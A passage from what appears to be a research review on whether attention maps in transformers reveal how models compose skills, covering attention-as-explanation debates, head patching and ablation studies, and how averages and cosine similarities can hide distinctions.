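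|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes from hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of short sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, so they captured something about which words matter that did not depend on the network that produced them. The imitators' weights usually worked much less well. On anaemia they worked just as well, perhaps because a few words decide most positive cases and an imitator has to attend to them too.

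But for all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter did obtain networks that predicted as well as the originals with very different attention. They conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how freely the weights can change, but concede that their own results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true interpretation from attention. They also accept the evidence that attention weights agree poorly with other measures of importance. This supports a weaker form of the objection, that although attention weights are informative about which words matter, networks that behave alike can have different maps.

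Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a faithful one describes what the network did. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. That defence does not help with composite tasks, where we want to know why a model answered "Poor Proud" and a plausible but false account would be no use.

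The column for uniform attention matters more here than it did in the original debate, because it shows that a network can distinguish inputs whose attention maps look the same. The uniform network for film reviews tells positive from negative reviews with an F1 score of 0.879. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the column to exclude tasks that do not need attention, and they dropped two news datasets on which the uniform network lost less than 0.01.

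All these results come from networks with a single attention layer near the output, or two at most. Serrano and Smith caution that the multi-head attention of language models may behave differently. A language model has many heads in each layer and further layers after them, so there are more ways for an attention weight not to match its effect on the output. This is a reason to test current models rather than a finding about them.

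Later work has continued both to use attention maps and to question them. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied classification tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the answer, and showed that training can produce accurate networks whose attention fails to identify that segment. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain which sentences of a legal case led to a prediction, but checks the explanation by removing those sentences. Removal can test a claim that the model uses particular sentences, but it doesn't help with a map that shows no difference, because there is nothing to remove.

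### Attention that persists after a skill stops working

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) extends the question to language models and composition. It uses a block of 20 learned vectors for each skill instead of demonstrations. The block takes the place of 20 tokens in the prompt, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. With both blocks in front of the input, the model should perform both operations.

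Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters had average accuracies between 0.9 and 6.4% on these composite digit tasks. When the same models applied one skill and then the other in a separate call, accuracy rose to between 88 and 100%. The models could therefore perform each skill separately, as models mostly could with the simple tasks of Liu and colleagues, but the skills interfered with each other when they shared a prompt.

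One possible explanation was that a few heads attend to the first skill, and that they stop attending to it when something comes between the skill and the digits. The researchers tested this on the three Qwen2.5 models in the study. They ranked the heads by how much attention weight went from the digits, the equals sign and the answer to the skill when the skill worked, leaving out the first token because it is an attention sink (a token that attracts weight whatever it contains). They then blocked the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads from attending to the skill. A set of heads passed if blocking it reduced the skill's effect by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 30 points more than blocking nearly any random set from the same layers.

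Sets of up to 16 heads passed in only 5 of 21 cases, each being one training run of one skill on one model. One more case needed 32 heads. In the other 15, the researchers found no small group of heads that the skill depended on.

The model numbers the positions in its prompt, and the researchers then skipped 20 numbers between the skill and the digits without inserting anything. The skill's effect almost vanished, appearing in at most 6.0% of outputs, yet the heads gave the skill nearly as much weight as before. The ratio of the new weight to the old was between 0.970 and 1.004 for the sets of heads that had passed the removal test, and between 0.898 and 1.004 when the top 16 heads for the remaining cases were included.

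This result clearly contradicts the inference that a model uses whatever it attends to. In the cases that passed, the removal test had shown that the model relied on these heads when the skill worked. After the gap, the heads kept attending to the skill, but the skill no longer affected the answer. The researchers add that the heads may no longer be passing on the same information.

When a real second skill followed, the weight on the first fell to between 0.172 and 0.833 of its former value. This drop alone does not show that lost attention caused the failure, because the gap causes the same failure with almost no loss of attention. Restoring the heads' outputs from a working prompt also raised accuracy on the combined task by no more than 0.8 points for the sets that had passed. Lost attention may contribute to the interference, but the evidence does not establish it as the cause.

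Another possible explanation is that the second skill distracts the model from the first. To test this, the researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to the second skill. The first skill still had no effect in any of the 22 cases they tried. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the hidden skill still takes up its 20 position numbers. Hiding it therefore recreates the empty gap, which alone is enough to disable the first skill.

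These results may not hold for demonstrations. Learned vectors can depend on the exact layout used in training, whereas demonstrations consist of ordinary words that the model has seen in many positions. The gap is also artificial, since ordinary text never skips position numbers. In addition, every first skill in the head test moves digits. The experiment shows that attention weights in a language model can stay stable while an effect is lost, but it does not show how often this happens with demonstrations.

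### Nested brackets without a nested map

A model can also make a distinction perfectly well when its attention weights are equal. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for texts made of nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. After `[()`, the only closing bracket that can follow is `]`.

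Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer model doesn't need a head that attends to the last open bracket, although one would expect this pattern and earlier work had reported it. If the first layer has already written each bracket's type and depth into its vector, the second layer can give every bracket the same weight, provided that the contributions of matching brackets cancel out.

In the following example, the first number in each value vector is for the outer level and the second is for the inner level. An opening square bracket adds 1 to the number for its level, and an opening round bracket subtracts 1. A closing bracket does the opposite of an opening bracket of the same type.

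| Text so far | Value vectors | Weights | Attention output | Closing bracket that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[()` | (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0.33, 0) | `]` |
| `(()` | (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (−0.33, 0) | `)` |

The inner pair cancels in both texts, and the sign of the remaining number shows which bracket is still open. The attention maps are identical, but the outputs point in opposite directions. Uniform attention can even be used to compute the depth. Averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket gives the depth divided by the length of the text, and a special starting token lets the model recover the length.

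Trained models can also perform a task without the expected attention pattern. Wen and colleagues trained models with two layers of one head each on texts with two types of bracket, nested at most four levels deep and shorter than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on texts of this kind, and models with fixed uniform attention exceeded 99%. Most of the learned maps showed no sign of the nesting. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the sum of squared differences between the attention weights in two maps of the same text averaged 2.20, while two random maps would differ by 2.85.

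The maps are not always so arbitrary. The average difference fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to one particular code for type and depth. The trained models also had not fully learned the rule, since their accuracy was far from perfect on texts of 400 to 500 brackets. A model that had learned it might have a more readable map, but the proof covers texts of any length. Accuracy on long texts also improved when Wen and colleagues trained models to let matching brackets cancel, so following the rule more closely did not require attention to the last open bracket.

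Wen and colleagues object to examining one part of a model in isolation, and they prove a similar result for single weight matrices. They think readable patterns can still arise, and they regard work that traces how several parts operate together as compatible with their results. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a recent survey of attention methods, Singh (2026) similarly holds that attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model implements.

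In the bracket example, the group averages used by Liu and colleagues would have missed the distinction between `[()` and `(()`, because the attention weights are the same. Their similarity matrix of attention outputs would have shown it, with a cosine similarity of −1. So an objection to attention weights alone does not discredit the matrix, which remains the better evidence for a missed composition.

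### What an absence in attention would have to exclude

To show that a model cannot tell `* Rich Humble` from `* Rich Humble #`, one must rule out every route by which the difference could reach its answer. The token just before the answer is the same in both prompts, but a head in layer 10 might add to that token's running vector the information that the query contains a hash sign. The information can remain there, so later layers can use it without fetching it again. The attention outputs of layers 15, 17 and 19 might then be nearly the same for simple and composite queries even though the model distinguishes them throughout.

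A distinction made in an earlier layer can affect where a head in layer 15 attends, because the head computes its query vector from the running vector, but it need not. A head can be insensitive to some directions in the running vector, and a head that attends to the right word to replace may do so whether or not the words will also change places.

The distinction could also be stored elsewhere in the prompt. A later layer might read it directly from the hash sign's vector, so a measurement at an earlier layer would come too soon. The part of a layer that processes each token separately could turn a small difference in its input into a large one in its output.

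The negative inference would work if every head in every layer produced exactly the same output at the last token for both queries. The running vectors there would then be identical, and the model would have to begin both answers in the same way. Checking this requires attention outputs from every layer instead of attention weights. But a single output that reliably differs at that token is enough to show that the model's vectors encode some difference between the queries.

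High similarity in three layers falls far short of this standard. The absence of a trace would be strong evidence against recognition only if recognition almost always left one. The contrast with opposition plus past tense suggests that recognition can leave a trace in those layers, but a single successful task cannot establish that it almost always does. A composite task that Mistral-7B solves while its attention outputs in these layers stay similar would be a counterexample.

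## The case for reading single heads and checking them by intervention

Some researchers accept that attention weights prove little by themselves, but use them to form hypotheses about what individual heads do. They work out where a head should attend if it does a particular job, then change the head to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. By this standard, Liu and colleagues' group averages and similarity matrix are inconclusive so far, because they do not identify a head whose effect on the answer is known.

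### Patching a head

The two common ways to intervene on a head are removal (ablation) and patching. Removal replaces the head's output with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts. Patching replaces it with the output the same head gives on a different prompt, called the counterfactual prompt.

In the earlier example, the original prompt ends in `* Rich Humble #` and the counterfactual prompt lacks the hash sign. A researcher can patch one head at "output:" with its activation from the counterfactual prompt. If this head carries the information that a swap is needed, the first word of the answer should shift from "Proud" towards "Poor".

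One head may shift the answer without reversing it, so researchers usually compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let Δ be the logit of "Poor" minus the logit of "Proud". The strength of a head's effect is then

score = (Δ_patched − Δ_original) / (Δ_counterfactual − Δ_original)

With made-up numbers, Δ might be −3 on the original prompt, 5 on the counterfactual prompt and 1 after patching. The score is (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5, so this head accounts for half of the shift. A score near 0 means patching the head made little difference.

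This method is hard to use on a model that misses the composition. If the model prefers "Poor Proud" equally strongly for both prompts, Δ is the same for both, so the formula's denominator is zero and there is no difference in the answers to trace back to a head. A researcher would need a comparison in which the model sometimes succeeds, such as the same query with the demonstrations in two different orders.

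Patching can also target the vectors inside a head. Replacing the query vector changes only where the head attends. Replacing the key vectors changes which tokens match the query, so the head may attend to the wrong place. Replacing the value vectors leaves the attention weights alone and changes what the head copies. These three tests can show whether a head matters because of its attention pattern or because of the content it passes on.

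### A logic problem with two rules

Hong and colleagues use all of these tests in *A Implies B*, the later version of their 2024 study of propositional logic. A typical problem has two rules (A or B implies C, and D implies E), three facts (A and D are true, and B is false) and the question of whether C is true.

The model must write a short proof, which here begins "A is true". To get this first letter right, it has to find the rule about C, check the facts about A and B, and choose the one that is true. The model is studied just before it writes this letter, because it must have done most of the reasoning by then. When models get an "or" problem wrong, they always start with the wrong letter.

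The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, with four solved problems at the start of the prompt, and Mistral-7B, with six. Half of the solved problems use the rule with "or" and half use the simple rule, in random order. Mistral-7B correctly answers 96% of problems with the simple rule and 70% of those with the "or" rule. Gemma-2-9B correctly answers about 83% of the "or" problems.

Hong and colleagues change the problem in three ways to make counterfactual prompts.

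| Change | First letter of the right answer | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about E instead of C | A becomes D | heads that respond to the question |
| Exchange the positions of the two rules | stays A | heads that look up a rule |
| Make A false and B true | A becomes B | heads that use the facts |

The researchers begin with the change of question. In Gemma-2-9B, only a few heads have high scores, and the parts of each layer that process tokens separately mostly score below 0.1. The researchers look at attention weights only after finding the high-scoring heads, which they then sort into four families. The table gives one head from each family.

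| Family | Head | Where it acts | What it attends to | Average weight | Vector that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | layer 19, head 11 | the letter in the question | the conclusion of the rule in question | over 85% | query |
| Mover | layer 23, head 6 | the colon before the answer | the letter in the question | about 50% | value |
| Fact-processing | layer 26, head 12 | the colon | the sentence with the right fact | about 60% | query |
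| Decision | layer 30, head 9 | the colon | the answer letter | about 80% | query |

In the example, the rule-locating head at the question's C attends to the C that ends "A or B implies C". That earlier C can hold information about the whole rule because it has already attended to the words before it. The mover head copies the result to the colon. There, the fact-processing head attends to "A is true" and the decision head picks out "A".

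The last three percentages leave out the demonstrations. If a fact-processing head put 70% of its total weight on the demonstrations, a figure of 60% would mean only 18% of the total. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how the model solves the new problem, but it would make the calculation useless for a composite query, where the question is how the model uses its demonstrations.

The mover head attends to the letter in the question whether that letter is C or E. Replacing the head's query or key vectors has little effect, but replacing its value vectors changes the answer. So a head can be essential for distinguishing two questions even when its attention map looks the same for both. Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention can be enough for the bracket sequences they studied, and the mover head is a comparable case in a pre-trained language model.

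The same families of heads appear in Mistral-7B. Of the attention weight that head 9 in layer 12 places outside the demonstrations, 93.0% goes to the conclusion of the right rule, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A mover head in layer 13 gives 54.2% to the letter in the question, while the next most attended token gets 5.2%. The fact-processing heads are less precise, attending mainly to the facts but favouring the right one only on some problems. Another mover head, in layer 15, acts as a mover only when the question is about the simple rule.

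Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the rule. When the researchers change one word to the other and patch these heads, the answer shifts strongly. They analysed this larger model less thoroughly, but these heads are perhaps the closest parallel to what a composite task needs, since the marks `*` and `#` also indicate which operation to apply.

### Testing what the patterns predict

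The better evidence in *A Implies B* for what a head does comes from interventions whose results can be predicted from its proposed role. An attention pattern and a high patching score are not enough to establish that role, because a head might attend to the right rule but affect the answer through something else it copies.

Swapping the two rules doesn't change the right answer, so their order should not affect the answer of a model that has found the relevant rule. But if the rule-locating heads receive the key vectors from the swapped prompt while everything else stays the same, they should attend to the wrong rule, and the model should do worse. In Mistral-7B, replacing the keys of these heads did raise the prediction error, and replacing the keys of the other heads found earlier had much less effect. The same experiment gave the expected result in Gemma-2-9B.

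Changing which fact is true separates the later steps in Mistral-7B. Among the key vectors in the facts, only those shared by four heads in layer 16 have much influence, scoring about 0.34. Two of these are the heads Hong and colleagues had called fact-processing heads. The decision heads' keys have little effect there, but the query vector of one decision head at the colon scores about 0.28. This fits the proposed sequence, in which fact-processing heads collect the truth values and the decision heads then use the result to choose a letter.

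They also test whether the four families together are enough. They let these heads respond to the actual prompt and fix every other head's output to what it would be if the question were about the other rule. In the next table, 1 means the model prefers the right answer as strongly as it does without intervention, and −1 means it prefers the answer to the other question just as strongly.

| Heads that respond to the actual prompt | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
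|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The result is impressive because the four families contain only 14 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads. The test identifies the heads that carry the difference between the two questions, while the rest of the model still supplies what the questions have in common. If a head outside the families does the same work for both questions, fixing its output removes nothing, so the result does not mean that 14 heads can solve the problem. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that wiping out the lower layers could break the whole process, and they consider verifying such a set of heads a major open problem.

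The choice of counterfactual prompt also affects which heads an intervention identifies. A group of four heads in layer 15 of Mistral-7B had little effect when the counterfactual prompt changed the question, but replacing their shared key raised the error when the prompt swapped the positions of the rules. On inspection, these heads also attended to the relevant rule, though less accurately.

### What supported the similarity matrix

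The similarity analysis that Liu and colleagues followed is in the appendix of *A Implies B* and concerns the small three-layer model described earlier. There was also evidence beyond the matrix and the subtraction test that this model tells the two kinds of puzzle apart.

Attention weights in the third layer provide further support. When the question concerns the simple chain of rules, the heads put over 90% of their weight on the letter in the question. When it concerns the chain with "and" or "or", that share is below 5%, and the heads attend to the rules and facts instead. So the direction that separates the two groups in the matrix also seems to control which tokens the next layer attends to.

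Hong and colleagues checked this by adding the average vector for the simple chain to the model's vectors on 500 puzzles about the other chain. The third layer then put over 95% of its attention weight on the letter in the question, as it does for the simple chain. Although the intervention produced the expected attention map, the model failed to begin its answer with the right letter for the simple chain on more than 90% of these puzzles.

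A likely reason is that the information was missing from the position the heads now attended to. A probe can read the first letter of the simple chain's answer from the second layer's vector at the question with over 97% accuracy when the question is about that chain. No probe at any layer or later position could recover the simple chain's answer with more than 32.7% accuracy when the question was about the other chain. Redirecting attention cannot help if the earlier layers have not produced the information. Making Mistral-7B attend to composite demonstrations might likewise fail to improve its answers.

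Liu and colleagues support their matrix from Mistral-7B with accuracy results and a second composite task instead of interventions or probes. Hong and colleagues found that, even on their own puzzles, the small model works differently from Mistral-7B. It mixes the steps and partly processes the answer in advance, whereas the large models do most of the processing after reading the question.

### Models trained on tasks with a known algorithm

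Another way to check an attention map is to train a model on a task with a known correct algorithm. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) does this with chains of letters. In one example, B is always A plus 1 and C is always B plus 2. The training data contain only short pieces of the full chain, mixed with unrelated letters. The test prompt shows complete chains such as `A=100, B=101, C=103` and then begins a new one with `A=105`. The model has to continue with B = 106 and C = 108.

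Yin and Wang's algorithm has two main steps. After a comma, it finds the current letter in an earlier example and writes the letter that came next there. After an equals sign, it finds the letter the current one depends on and calculates the new value. They prove that a two-layer model can carry out the algorithm and that it gives the right answer on both the training pieces and the full test chains.

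The attention maps of a trained three-layer model match the first step. In one layer, each comma attends to the two letters before it. In the next layer, the comma after the current letter attends to the comma right after the required next letter in the earlier example. This is the induction mechanism from the background section, with information stored at the commas.

For the second step, Yin and Wang changed one earlier value in the prompt and trained a probe to recover the new value from the model's vectors. The probe succeeded in 74 to 84% of cases when the current letter depended on the changed value, and in 2 to 12% when it did not. So the model retrieves the relevant value and mostly not the others. A probe cannot show that the model uses what it retrieves, but the correct answers do, since the model could not calculate 106 without getting the value of A from somewhere.

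On chains of five letters, models with two layers of two heads each completed every test chain correctly, but models with one layer of one head completed only 2%. The smaller models still calculated individual values perfectly but could not find the next letter, a step that needs two layers of attention.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task that repeats the induction step k times, each time starting from the previous result. They prove that a model of reasonable size needs only a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of k, and that it can't manage with fewer. The models they trained followed the same pattern and resembled the theoretical solution. For long chains, then, some layers must cover several steps at once. Someone who expected one layer of attention for each operation would look for the wrong map,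 even in a model that composes the operations correctly.

Maps are much easier to interpret in these studies because the researchers can derive what to look for. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for how Mistral-7B should answer `* Rich Humble #`. The model could apply opposition and then swap, swap first, or learn the two as a single operation from the composite demonstrations, and we would expect different attention in each case.

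### Choosing heads by their pattern

In *A Implies B*, the researchers found heads by their effect on the answer and then examined their attention. Many studies work in the other direction and pick heads whose attention looks right before testing them. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows how unreliable that first step is. (This is not the Xu behind the 2024 test suite.)

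The experiments cover three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional models, while OLMoE sends each token through 8 of 64 specialised subnetworks. The four tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, naming a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city.

The name task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small found "name-mover" heads that attend to Mary at the end of the sentence, and other heads that attend to John and suppress his name. Xu ranked the heads of each model by how closely their attention matched these patterns and removed the top five of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. For comparison, Xu removed five random heads from the same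 layers and repeated this ten times.

The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The brackets contain the mean and standard deviation for random heads.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that favour the right name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Five that favour the repeated name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

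Heads that attend to the right name clearly matter in OLMoE. Removing them from Pythia does no harm, although Pythia's best head favours the right name more strongly than any head in the other two models. Performance rises by 7 points, but this is only about one standard deviation above the result for removing random heads, so it is weak evidence that these heads reduce performance. In OLMo, removing them lowers performance by 17 points, which is also within one standard deviation of the random result.

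Pythia depends much more on heads that attend to the previous token. Removing such heads lowers accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raises it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. All three models nearly always give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, yet they rely on different kinds of head.

The city task gives an even clearer warning against relying on attention maps alone. A prompt might be "Anna lives in Paris. Peter lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that best matched the expected attention to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, so they are attention sinks that also attend to the cities. When Xu excluded such heads before choosing the top five, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding them failed in OLMo, where the task depends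 on some of the attention sinks.

Xu concludes that the procedure of selecting and removing heads works across models, but the heads it finds do not carry over. The paper reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads at a comparable effect size. This is limited evidence, because effect sizes would rarely match anyway. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token are the most important group on three of the four tasks. The results on the name task are better evidence that similar behaviour can depend on different heads.

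This is a serious problem for anyone who would identify the head that recognises a composition by looking for one that attends from a composite query to the composite demonstrations. It is less of a problem for Hong and colleagues, who did not select their heads by pattern. They found similar families of heads in three models, which seems to conflict with Xu's results. But they derived the families separately for each model and allowed them to differ in detail, whereas Xu applied fixed patterns from earlier work.

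### Backup heads and other errors of ablation

Removing a head can also mislead. If two heads write the same information and either is enough, removing one leaves the answer unchanged. Testing heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them. A backup head is a more difficult case, because it contributes little until another head fails.

Pythia's name-attending heads may be an example. Removing them alone did no harm, while removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered the score by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, so the name-attending heads accounted for about 20 more points once the others were gone. With both groups removed, the model favoured the wrong name on average. Xu takes this as evidence of a partly redundant route but still classifies the name-attending heads as mere correlates of the task,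 which seems too strong. However, the random controls only cover groups of five heads, so part of the extra loss could come from removing ten heads at once.

*A Implies B* reports a similar problem in Mistral-7B, where heads share key and value vectors in groups of four. Patching one head may have little effect because others in its group do similar work. When the researchers patched whole groups, they found one in layer 9 that the single-head test had largely missed, and they added two of its heads to the rule-locating family.

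Xu recommends testing each selected head individually, and suggests that the effect of a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. This doesn't hold in the paper's results for the city task. In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads raised accuracy by between 13 and 23 points, so the sum is at least 65, but removing all five raised it by only 37. Individual tests can separate helpful heads from harmful ones, but they can't detect heads that substitute for each other.

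Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. The five heads that Xu selected in OLMo for continuing sequences are all in the first layer, and removing them lowered accuracy by 81 points. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average, so much of the damage comes from disrupting the model's basic processing of its input. Without the random comparison, these heads would look far more specific to the task than they are.

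Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the effect. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed OLMoE's accuracy, but it reduced the average logit gap between the right and the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads would have seemed unimportant if only accuracy had been measured.

If Mistral-7B gives the same answers after researchers remove a head that attends to composite demonstrations, the intact model may still use that head, because other heads may substitute for it once it is gone. Researchers would have to remove the head together with its possible substitutes. The model's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and researchers cannot test every larger combination, so attention patterns remain useful for choosing candidates.

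## Whether averages and cosine similarities can hide a distinction the model makes

Group-average attention and the similarity matrix both reduce a lot of information to a few numbers. Both could miss a distinction between composite and simple queries that a model makes in only a few heads, or along one direction of a long vector. This is a realistic worry, since Hong and colleagues found that 14 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads carried nearly all of the difference between two logic questions.

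### Two heads out of 32

Mistral-7B has 32 heads in each layer. Liu and colleagues give group averages by layer and do not mention individual heads, so they presumably averaged over all 32. As a made-up example, suppose that two of these heads specialise in composite demonstrations while the other 30 treat all demonstrations alike. The prompt has ten demonstrations of opposition, ten of swap and five that combine both, all equally long. Each head puts 80% of its attention weight on the demonstrations.

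| Heads | Weight on each composite demonstration | Weight on each simple demonstration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialised heads | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| 30 other heads | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1 |
| Average of all 32 | 3.75% | 3.06% | 1.22 |

Averaged across the heads, a twelvefold preference shrinks to a difference of 22%. That would fit Liu and colleagues' description of somewhat more attention to composite demonstrations, but of roughly the same order. A layer without specialised heads, in which every head gave slightly more attention to the composite demonstrations, would fit it too. The preference could even disappear from the averages, which would be equal if the 30 other heads gave 2.61% of their attention to each composite demonstration and 3.35% to each simple one.

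The measure also averages over the tokens of the query. Suppose the query has ten tokens, and the two specialised heads attend much more to the composite demonstrations only at the last token, where the answer begins and the difference matters most. At the other nine, they behave like the rest of the heads. The averages are then 3.26% and 3.19%, a difference of about 2%, which is too small to notice on a bar chart.

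### Group size and attention sinks

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of group size. Without this division, the five composite demonstrations out of 25 would get only a fifth of the total attention even if every token received equal weight.

Totals are still useful, because they show how much of a head's attention goes to each group. Suppose a head gives each composite demonstration 12 times as much weight as each simple one. With five composite and 20 simple demonstrations, the composite group gets 75% of the weight the head puts on demonstrations. With two composite and 60 simple demonstrations, it gets 29%. The ratio between the per-token averages is 12 in both cases, so it doesn't show this change. But the lower total doesn't mean that the head gives each composite demonstration less weight relative to a simple one, because only the number of demonstrations in each group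 has changed.

Attention sinks complicate both measures. A head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and many heads then put their weight on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024). Xu reports from a companion study that such heads make up 43 to 78% of all heads in models that use about a billion parameters per token. The share depends on the training data and is higher in conventional models than in those with specialised subnetworks. It may well be different in Mistral-7B.

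How much an attention sink distorts the group averages depends on which group, if any, includes the first token. Liu and colleagues do not mention a separate start token. Suppose the 25 demonstrations have ten tokens each, and a head gives 70% of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If that first token belongs to an opposition demonstration, the average for opposition is 0.82% per token, while the other two groups average 0.12%. This nearly sevenfold gap comes entirely from which demonstration is first, so a different shuffle could give another group the higher average.

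Attention sinks distort the group averages less if the first token is a special start token outside all the groups. Sink heads then add almost nothing to any group's average, and the ratio between groups depends mostly on the remaining heads. Sinks would still make the attention maps for the two kinds of query look alike, because if a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token for both, its maps can differ only in how they distribute the other 10%.

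### Selected heads and average heads

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) measures how far a few selected attention heads can differ from the average. Each prompt contains several earlier scored outputs for the same input and instructs the model to produce one that would score higher. Although this task isn't composite, it raises a similar question about whether attention follows the property of the examples that matters for the answer.

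For each head, they modelled the attention weight αᵢ on example i as

αᵢ = β₀ + βᵣrᵢ + βₚpᵢ + βₛsᵢ + error

where rᵢ is the example's score, pᵢ its position in the prompt and sᵢ its similarity to the query. They then divided the size of βᵣ by the size of the largest of the three coefficients, so a value of 1 means that the score has the largest coefficient. In Llama-3-8B, the result was 0.84 for heads that track scores and 0.31 for all heads. An average over all heads would therefore give little idea of what the selected heads do.

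Part of this gap results from the selection method. Kaneko and Baldwin chose 12 of 256 heads because the heads' query and key vectors matched more strongly for higher-scoring examples, and these matches determine the attention weights. An intervention gives better evidence that the selected heads are special. Halving their output weakened the correlation between an example's score and the change in its probability by 35%, whereas halving the output of random heads from similar layers weakened it by only 3%.

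The examples also appeared in ascending order of score, so a head that favours recent examples would seem to track scores. This preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on a reading task the correlation between scores and attention, averaged over models, was 0.45 with decimal scores in the prompt and 0.04 in a control condition without them.

However, averaging did not erase the effect. Attention averaged over all layers and heads of Llama-3-8B had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the scores (by coincidence the same number as above), and the correlation reached 0.54 in the best layer. Whether an average preserves a signal depends on how many heads carry it and how strongly. A clear difference in the average is informative, but a small one may hide a large difference in a few heads.

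Another problem is that much of a head's behaviour is not specific to the prompt. A head may connect one hash sign with another in any text, and group averages include this attention along with attention that is specific to the prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, developed a way to separate the two. They run a model on a large collection of texts and record, for each head, how much attention one type of token usually gives another and what content the head usually passes on. (All occurrences of "October" are the same type.) This gives an expected contribution for the head, which they subtract from its actual contribution. The remainder can come from unusual attention weights or unusual content in the value vectors.

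Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues could replace every head with its average behaviour without making the model's predictions worse. A gap between the heads' actual and average behaviour appeared around the time induction heads form. In trained models, this gap tended to be larger on prompts that required more in-context learning. Heads already known for in-context learning had some of the largest gaps, but so did some heads that track position. A large gap therefore helps to find candidate heads but doesn't show what they do.

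Adler and colleagues also inserted the remainders from one task's demonstrations into other prompts and found that this could make the model perform that task. Heads chosen by the size of their remainder worked about as well as heads chosen by intervention. For composite prompts, the method could reveal heads that attend to the composite demonstrations more than the marks and the recurring "input:" and "output:" would predict.

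### High similarity between groups that are easy to separate

The similarity matrix has a related weakness, which a made-up example illustrates. Suppose each attention output has 4,096 entries and is the sum of three parts. The first has length 10 and is the same for every query. The second has length 1 and points in one direction for composite queries and in the opposite direction for simple ones. The third is random noise of length 3, independent for each query. In so many dimensions the three parts are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so the squared length of each vector is about 100 + 1 + 9 = 110.

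| Contribution to the dot product of two outputs | Queries of the same kind | Queries of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 100 | 100 |
| Task part | 1 | −1 |
| Noise | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | 101 | 99 |
| Cosine similarity (total divided by 110) | 0.918 | 0.900 |

These similarities are nearly the same, but a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold, could separate the two groups with almost no errors. Along the direction of the task part, composite queries are centred on 1 and simple queries on −1, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 3/√4096, or about 0.05.

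In this example the matrix contains the distinction, since a gap of 0.018 is large compared with the variation in individual similarities, which is only about 0.0015. But on a heat map with colours running from 0 to 1, the gap would take up less than 2% of the scale, and a reader would see a uniform square. Printing the two averages or using a narrower range of colours would reveal the blocks. Liu and colleagues say that similarities between the groups are at the same level as those within them, but this description is too coarse to rule out a gap of this size.

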